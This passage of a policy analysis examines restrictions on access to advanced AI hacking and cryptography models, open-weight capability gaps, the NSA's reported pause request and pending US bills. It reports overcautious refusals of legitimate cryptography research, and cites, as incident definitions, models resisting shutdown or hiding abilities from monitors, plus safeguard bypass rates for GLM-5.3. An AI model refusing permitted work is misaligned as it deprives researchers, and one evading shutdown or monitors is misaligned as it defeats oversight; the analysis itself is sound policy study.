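The hacking gap is the one that matters for decisions about access. It should be measured from the day trusted defenders get a model to the day anyone can download an equally capable one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which the institute published on 8 December, describes its latest test, in which both models attacked new simulated networks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June, so the gap in this case was the 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

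*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the smallest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks again had no human defenders.

| Estimate in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
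| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Launch of Mythos 5 to release of Kimi's weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Testers can also give weaker models the same code in which a restricted model found flaws. Anthropic did this in June for the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable, and several weaker models found them too.

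Such tests can make a weak model look better than it is at searching a whole program, because someone has already singled out the code. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 90% of flawed functions (small blocks of code) but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. If testers show it one flawed function, it will usually get the answer right. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would find nine flaws and raise about 500 false alarms. Someone would then have to check all of these reports to find the real flaws, so the model would be of little use.

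A model can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes, though the model still has to work out how to attack it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack six Firefox versions using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 each. The first test counted patches and the second counted Firefox versions, so the results do not show that GLM-5.3 is better.

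The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also used a second, unpublished flaw, so GLM-5.3 was not relying only on published information. But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on experiments and setup, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers spent roughly another $100,000.

### What six months can buy

A six-month lead helps only if developers patch a flaw and users install the patch within those six months. Anthropic's public count of open-source flaws suggests that many repairs take longer. By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported, and by 2 November, 629 had been patched. Even if all the patched flaws were among those reported by 22 May, only 39% of the 1,596 would have had an announced patch after more than five months.

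Users then have to install the patches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. Others take far longer to update, and Sanabria (2026) writes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that years-old flaws still keep attackers "well fed".

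Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws a month, and checking a flaw, writing a patch and installing it takes four months. With a six-month lead, they can fix the 2,000 flaws found in the first two months before attackers get an equally good model. The patches for the other 4,000 come too late. With a three-month lead, they fix none in time.

The number of flaws closed in time is 1,000 for each month by which the lead exceeds the repair time. Making repairs a month faster therefore closes as many flaws in time as extending the lead by a month, and it does not require keeping the model from anyone.

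This calculation is too pessimistic in assuming the worst about unpatched flaws, because attackers who get the model still have to find them while defenders keep fixing them. But a patch can also reveal a flaw before users are protected, which makes the calculation too optimistic. GLM-5.3 built its fastest Firefox attack in 12 hours, while Firefox and Chrome ship updates once a week. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them sooner.

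### Does restriction still achieve anything?

The best open model that the AI Security Institute tested in the summer of 2026 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on the institute's short tasks. Opus 4.6 had been far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so it was too early to conclude that open models had made restrictions pointless, as some commentators did that summer. Uren (2026) argued this on 26 June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

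Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month without much visible change. A wave of serious flaw disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still mostly defends the claim but doubts that "fine" describes the expensive and difficult work ahead.

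The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what would have happened if attackers had had the weights of a model like Mythos in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to find and fix software flaws for more than four months. In April, attackers would have faced software that nobody had yet searched with such a model.

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos to give defenders this head start. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that the company expected similar models to spread, and that Glasswing let defenders search their software before attackers had such models. Even a temporary restriction was therefore useful, provided the partners repaired many of the flaws they found.

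The availability of open-weight models also implies that each restriction should end at some point. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, refusing an honest tester a model as capable as Mythos 5 does little to hinder attackers. There is still a case for restricting more capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the institute's hardest simulated network. Kimi and Mythos 5 both failed that test. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. A gatekeeper could promise to review each restriction when an open-weight model matches the restricted one.

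### Who could stop an open release?

Developers disagree about what they owe the public before publishing weights. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, criticise Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

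SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave the earlier GLM-5.2 hacking and sensitive biology tasks and found that the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also covers the opposing view from the head of Hugging Face.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model first. Two weeks is enough to warn the makers of important software, but too short for most repairs. Moonshot's approach was to reduce a dangerous ability before release. This could last longer than training the model to refuse, though users can retrain a model they have downloaded. K3.1 Pro evidently still had considerable hacking ability after this. It did not refuse any of the AI Security Institute's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

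The US government has tested open models but has not set up a process for restricting them. Its voluntary framework reportedly covers only closed models, and officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, after Z.ai had released the model.

The US government could outlaw publishing dangerous weights, but the law would bind mainly American developers. Only the Chinese government could order Moonshot or Z.ai to delay a release. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was released on 1 December. By Raschka's measure of general ability, it trails the leading models by nearly three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Banning models like Ergo would deprive American users of a domestic option, while attackers could still use Kimi.

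A narrower American rule could require testing before a company publishes the weights of a model more capable than any open-weight model already available. The current framework offers testing before release only for closed models. It should give priority to open models, because companies cannot withdraw them after release as they can closed ones.

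## The NSA's request to pause AI cryptography research

An AI company can keep both a model and its discoveries secret. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The agency reportedly feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet.

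Much of that encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, an old and widely used method, depends on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. Newer methods use elliptic curves. If somebody finds a shortcut for solving the problem behind a method, every program that uses the method becomes weaker at once. Engineers then have to replace the method, which takes years.

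They had already begun to do so, because a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both RSA and elliptic curves. In 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics.

### What the NSA asked for

According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), unnamed people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that the NSA wanted the companies to leave any further research to a small team working closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA.

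*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

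VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking as Top Labs Pause Crypto Research* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had. Anthropic had held off on cryptography research since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. In mid-November, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, barred staff from using its models on mathematics that might defeat encryption and warned that success could "melt the internet".

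The NSA was also considering wider restrictions, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, commercial users would get less help finding weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Clearances normally go only to American citizens, so requiring them would probably exclude some of the companies' researchers.

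On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause, as DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The evidence for the request therefore still comes from anonymous sources, though those cited by several news organisations agree on the main point.

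### What the companies told the public

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the two companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

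The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. But they did not mention a pause, name the affected methods, give a date for publishing the details or say what the NSA could do with the findings in the meantime.

Outsiders have had to rely on leaks. The Financial Times' sources said that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites and online banking, while the New York Times identified elliptic curves as an area of concern. Official statements were also hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other government bodies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, because spies can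 record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they can exploit the weakness.

The silence also led to rumours and confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that much of the internet was days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some people confused the secret findings with four papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November about a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards.

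Anthropic had been open about its cryptography research before. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic has apparently published attacks that pose no immediate danger and withheld those that might. The distinction is sensible, but the company could make it a written policy and say how long it will withhold a finding.

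### The argument for careful disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants companies to continue their research but be careful about publishing it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). When a discovery threatens systems in use, people may need time to assess it and respond before anyone publishes it. Goldwasser also welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers.

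Goldwasser sees slowing the research differently, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. And no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. For example, British government mathematicians secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and American academics rediscovered and published them within a few years.

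Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others without that interest make similar arguments. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warns that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already moving to new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). A weakness found in 2026 costs far less to fix than one found after every bank has installed the new method.

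### The case for a pause

According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' cryptography research and use it to break encryption. A mathematical shortcut may fit on a few pages, and a spy who stole it would not need the model that found it. The company could never take it back. The companies handle their own security, and each further advance adds to what could be stolen.

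Defenders also gain less from this research than from a search for software flaws. Developers have to find a flaw before they can fix it. But a bank that still uses elliptic curves should replace them however the attack works, and the NSA has already told organisations to move to the new standards. More work on breaking the old methods might make that advice more urgent without changing it.

This is a good argument for pausing attacks on RSA and elliptic curves but a poor one for pausing attacks on their replacements, because engineers need to know about any serious weakness in a new standard before they install it everywhere. If news accounts are right that the request covers cryptography research in general, it is too broad.

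The benefit of a pause also depends on how long the encrypted data must stay private. Suppose a hospital must keep records private for ten years. It needs three years to replace its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption five years from now. They can store whatever the hospital sends during those three years and read it later. With a one-year pause, they would read the records in year six instead of year five, when all of them are still sensitive. Finishing the replacement a year sooner would protect everything the hospital sends in the third year.

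A pause is more useful for digital signatures, which prove who authorised a payment. A forged signature works only while banks still accept the old method, so a pause that lasts until they replace it could prevent the harm completely.

### New limits on other people's research

By 8 December, Anthropic had extended the restrictions to its customers, banning them from using Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems that protect it. The ban also covers attacks on the post-quantum standards and applies to everyone, including security workers Anthropic has verified. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that such limits could do lasting damage to public research and give the NSA control over the field, which it has sought for decades.

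Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 60 in every million sessions on its Opus models. But few people are cryptographers, and if cryptography research made up 100 of every million sessions, the safeguards could affect more than half of it. Anthropic accepts that they may block some permitted work, including designing new cryptography and researching number theory. It does not intend them to stop people from adding encryption to an app or finding bugs in cryptographic code.

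Grubbs had already heard from colleagues that the leading models now refuse their ordinary academic requests. He expects large companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers won't get. The limits could also hinder the engineers who have to work out which systems are vulnerable and design replacements.

Some industry leaders would give the government more control. Sam Altman endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptography research and its publication. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that certain dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might belong only to government institutions and national laboratories, an arrangement that would exclude trusted partners outside the government.

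### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The American government has tried to keep civilian cryptography secret before. In 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on patent applications for a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. Anyone who broke such an order risked two years in prison. After public protests, officials lifted both orders within months.

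The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an understanding with universities. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee made up mostly of people from outside the NSA would consider disputes, but authors could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers ignored the arrangement. Others sent in their papers, and the agency objected to few of them.

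Companies found it harder to ignore the NSA. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers, and Xerox agreed. But a programmer named John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government after officials told him that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, he argued that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal judge agreed, and so did two of three appeal judges in 1999. The appeal judges objected that the rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The appeal court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the case never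 produced a final appeal ruling.

| Dispute | What the government tried to control | Binding? | What a researcher could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders, 1978 | Inventions in patent applications | Yes | Appeal to the Commerce Secretary |
| Review of papers, from 1981 | Academic publication | No | Publish anyway |
| *Bernstein*, from 1995 | Publication of encryption code | Yes | Sue |
| NSA request, 2026 | Research with AI models, and its findings | Apparently not | Companies can refuse; outsiders have no known route |

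The appeal judges' 1999 objections apply well to an unpublished request with no known end date. But Bernstein wanted to publish and could show a court who was stopping him. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen not to publish their methods, and both need the government's goodwill when they release new models. A mathematician whom Claude refuses to help would have an even harder case. The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so the mathematician would have to show that officials had coerced Anthropic.

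The largest difference is that two companies now hold the findings. Davida and Bernstein understood their own work and could explain it to colleagues. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI made these discoveries while testing models that nobody outside the companies can use, so academics cannot easily repeat the work.

The closest precedent is IBM's decision in the 1970s, after discussions with the NSA, to keep secret a powerful way of attacking ciphers. IBM's researchers discovered the method while designing the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in 1977, and strengthened the standard against it. Two Israeli cryptographers published the method independently around 1990. The secrecy protected users of the standard, but for some fifteen years other designers did not know they had to defend their ciphers against the attack.

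### Who can tell when secrecy has lasted too long?

In 2026 the public at least knows that the weaknesses exist. The companies also spoke to CAISI, so more than one agency knows something about the weaknesses. But everyone known to have the details is either part of the US government or a company that wants good relations with it. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a delay.

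NIST would be a more natural judge because it sets the civilian standards. But Christopher Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, panic on X* that NIST has said very little, and that the most useful technical information so far has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

A judge would have to see the findings, because outsiders can test only some attacks without knowing how they work. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a secret key. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat easier to break may still take more computing power to run than anyone has. A computer can check a mathematical proof that such an attack works, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right claim. If VandeHei's sources are correct that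 the companies have not broken encryption, the companies' findings probably need this kind of expert review.

A small panel could decide whether to keep the research unpublished. Its members would come from NIST and from universities that receive no money from the companies or the NSA. Every 90 days, the companies and the NSA would have to convince the panel that publication would still do more harm than good. The panel could order them to name the affected cryptographic methods before it released any details of the attack, so that users would know what to replace first. Because the same methods protect people everywhere, the panel should also include cryptographers from allied countries.

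The companies have said they will not publish exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders may never learn how long they waited. They could at least publish a dated cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, as Anthropic already does for open-source flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. After that, the old weaknesses will mostly endanger other people, so the first outside review should happen well before the companies finish the move.

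## Access rules set by law: dangerous pathogens and the bills before Congress

American law already controls access to one kind of dual-use material. The Federal Select Agent Program decides who may work with germs and toxins that could be used as weapons but that scientists also need to develop vaccines and treatments. The statutes behind the program set out who makes each decision, on what grounds, and how someone can appeal a refusal.

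Congress built the programme in stages. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post. He was convicted of fraud, because having the bacteria was not a crime. In 1996 Congress passed a law regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and required background checks.

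### How the select agent rules work

The Departments of Health and Agriculture publish a list of about 60 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. They must review it at least every two years, considering how badly each agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. For toxins, the rules set the most a lead researcher may hold without registering, such as 1,000 milligrams of ricin or one milligram of botulinum toxin.

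A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. To register, it describes the work, the rooms and its security plans, and names a "responsible official" who is accountable for compliance. The rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require this official to have a physical presence at the laboratory and to ensure that every room containing a listed agent is inspected once a year.

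Everyone who will handle an agent sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which checks them against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The grounds for refusal are set by law and include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use and a dishonourable discharge from the military. The FBI does not judge whether the applicant is a good scientist. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's reliability.

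The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the latest available, lists 196 inspection visits, 8,902 people with active risk assessments and 18 people denied access. If about a third of the approvals come up for renewal each year, the FBI refuses roughly one applicant in 165. The rate is low probably in part because laboratories can read the grounds for refusal and do not put forward people who would fail.

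Anyone who keeps a listed agent without registering risks five years in prison, or ten if the law bars them from having it. Officials can also fine a laboratory or suspend its registration. A person who is refused access has 180 days to appeal to the department in writing, and a laboratory has 30 days. Either can then go to a federal court, where the government may show the judge secret evidence in private.

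### What the programme misses and what it costs

A background check cannot predict what an approved person will do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after the new checks began. He died before a trial, and a National Academies panel later found the scientific evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested.

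Registered laboratories also make mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had spent more than a decade shipping live anthrax spores that its staff believed were dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received them. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed agent, and the university did not report it. After an activist uncovered the case through public-records requests, the CDC suspended the university's research on listed agents, and the university paid $1m.

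An internal review from 2015, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, found that officials had few penalties to choose from and struggled to match them to the seriousness of a violation. It also called for officials to issue inspection reports faster and regularly publish figures on delays. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reports that it issued 164 inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within 30 business days, despite a 43-day lapse in federal funding. Such figures don't help terrorists, and AI companies could publish similar ones about their reviews of applicants.

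In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared studies of live anthrax and Ebola with studies of a bacterium that was not on the list. They estimated that the new laws had made each published paper on the listed agents two to five times as expensive. Some of this increase may have come from the large increase in funding after 2001, since new funding usually takes time to produce papers.

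### How far the comparison with AI holds

A company that keeps its model's weights is in much the same position as a registered laboratory. Both hold something dangerous that defenders need, and both could lose it through theft or a careless employee. The select agent rules also show that a government can divide decisions about access. Two departments set the list of agents, the FBI checks people who seek access, the laboratory supervises them, and a court hears the final appeal.

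A list of named items suits pathogens better than AI models. Anthrax will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, while an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 about five months after partners received Mythos 5. If officials had put Mythos 5 on a list that they reviewed every two years, it could have stayed there for about 19 months after the open-weight model matched it. An AI law should instead describe dangerous abilities and end the restriction on a model once anyone can download another with the same abilities.

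Dangerous AI models also have more potential users than dangerous pathogens do. A scientist has to enter a secure room to handle Ebola, but a model's users can be anywhere, and OpenAI alone planned to verify thousands of individuals. If 100,000 security workers applied for access, the FBI would have to check more than 30 times as many people as it probably checks for pathogens in a year, including many foreigners whose records it cannot see.

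Remote access makes supervision easier, though. An AI company can record every request and cut off a user within seconds, whereas a laboratory may not notice a missing drop of culture. Companies could therefore check most users against criteria set by law. The government could check only the few people who need the most dangerous capabilities, and hear appeals from anyone.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would write some of these decisions into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the broader one. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

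The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict such a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, in one incident. A model could create that risk by giving help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

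The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a present or impending *risk*, so a danger that exists today would count even if the harm were years away. The bill also leaves unclear what happens when several models have the same ability. It exempts information available from sources other than AI models. Anthropic's defence in June, that rival models could write the same exploit, would not fit that exemption. Anthropic could still argue that the help was "publicly available", and a court would have to decide.

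An emergency order under the bill could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", or to particular uses and channels. The Secretary could therefore let power companies use a restricted model and forbid it to everyone else. That would in effect create a list of trusted partners, even though the bill has no rule on who should get early access.

The procedure is much better than the one the Commerce Department used in June:

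1. The Secretary issues a provisional order describing the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. Congress gets a copy within three days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer the evidence, and prove that it supports the order.
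3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Until then, courts may hear only constitutional claims.

Under these rules, a provisional order against Fable on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July without a judge examining the evidence. The real order ended after 18 days. If the provisional order had ended as quickly, Anthropic would have had a written explanation and the right to a hearing, but no ruling. Its customers would have had no explanation and no right to a hearing, which the bill gives only to the developer. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order that lapsed.

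The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure. Another export order like the one in June would therefore be harder to defend, unless officials gave a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign army would use the model.

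For routine monitoring, the largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If one found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but each developer would choose its own. A verifier that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the company.

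### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the second bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the government could order the shutdown of an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower and would allow such an order only after a "covered incident".

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), these incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100m in economic damage also counts. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it, like Amazon's in June, would probably not qualify. The bill mainly addresses loss of control and would do little to determine who may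 use a model that works as intended.

The bill would still affect access by requiring companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security identified as a risk. After an incident, the Secretary could order such a suspension. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if it received no answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the suspension in a federal appeals court without waiting for a final order, but the suspended user would have no right to appeal.

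The table compares both bills with the select agent rules.

| Decision | Select agent rules | FRONTIER Act emergency powers and monitoring | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Published list | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An incident has occurred |
| Who qualifies | People who pass an FBI check | Anyone the company accepts and an order does not exclude | Anyone the company accepts and an order does not exclude |
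| Conditions of use | Federal safety and security rules | The company's terms, plus any order | The company's terms, plus any order |
| Monitoring | Laboratories and federal inspectors | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The company, with a federal audit after an order |
| Withdrawal and appeal | Laboratories and individuals can appeal | Developer gets a hearing, then court after a final order | Company can go to court at once |

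Neither bill has an equivalent of the FBI check, which relies on published grounds that an applicant can read and contest. Both would regulate the companies but let them make most of the decisions to refuse access, so a security researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI turned away would be no better off.

### Who should test the models?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would control how companies build models more strictly than either bill. It would have five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators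 inside the company.

This outline would change little about four of the five decisions about access. It deals mainly with the threshold, by having outsiders judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. If a model were safe enough for some users but too dangerous for others, the company would still need rules for telling those users apart.

In June, OpenAI proposed a weaker check, which Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Every frontier model would have to go through testing at CAISI, the government's testing centre, before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the company could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. A staff shortage at CAISI would therefore not delay releases, but dangerous models could be released before testing was finished. Under Amodei's approach, officials could stop a dangerous model, but a staff shortage might also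 delay a safe one.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to make sure independent testers have enough money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, suggests using research centres that the federal government already funds, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with classified work. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for income.

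Under Liu's proposal, the Defense Department would appoint these centres to check the tests created under the June executive order, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would separate writing the tests from checking them. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also sponsors the centres Liu names, so they would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but not fully independent of the NSA. A centre sponsored by another department could repeat a sample of the tests, particularly when a company disputed a result.

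Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, so that a firm could work out whether it qualified. Of these proposals, this one is closest to the published grounds in the select agent rules. It would help a small water company more than extra model testing would, because it addresses the decision that keeps the company out. To be fair to applicants, NIST's criteria would also need a deadline for answers and someone to hear appeals.

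### Letting a sector body decide

NIST cannot know every supplier that a bank or hospital depends on, so the Comcast paper proposes that councils of government and industry work out the rules for early access. A sector body could go further and decide on applications, as FINRA, a private organisation funded by securities firms, decides which American stockbrokers and brokerage firms may do business. Anyone FINRA refuses can appeal to a federal regulator and then to a court.

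Such a body could hire specialists and learn quickly which software matters most. The president could not fire its managers, as he can the heads of most independent agencies. To stop established firms from excluding competitors, professional staff would have to make the decisions without votes from member firms, and a federal agency would need the power to overturn those decisions.

The law may also require the appeal. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the government regulator had reviewed the case, because a private body probably cannot hold that much power on its own. For access to AI models, a sensible arrangement would have NIST write the criteria, sector bodies apply them and a federal office hear appeals. Companies could still cut off a user at once if they saw signs of an attack.

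### Does Congress have to authorise restrictions?

A president can ask a company to hold back a model, but needs legal authority to force it to do so. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Under the more recent "major questions doctrine", an agency that wants to use an old law for something of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power.

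*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models, though existing emergency powers might cover a true emergency. The Commerce Department relied on export law in June, but no court decided whether that law applies to remote use of a model.

A clear statute would remove much of this doubt. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Secretary restrict a model's use by particular people, so a court would not need to guess whether Congress intended to allow this. The AI Kill Switch Act is more open-ended, because it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update each year which companies and systems it covers. A company the Secretary added later could argue that Congress never decided to regulate it.

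The Center for American Progress has proposed safeguards for when officials restrict a model, including court review and a possible congressional override. It wants these safeguards to apply no matter which law officials use, and to cover open-weight models too.

A congressional override would be hard to use against a president who supports the restriction. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its vote alone. It has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress would have more control if a restriction ended after, say, six months unless both houses voted to extend it. The president would then need a majority in both houses to keep the restriction, instead of just over a third of one house to sustain a veto.

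### Does the First Amendment protect models?

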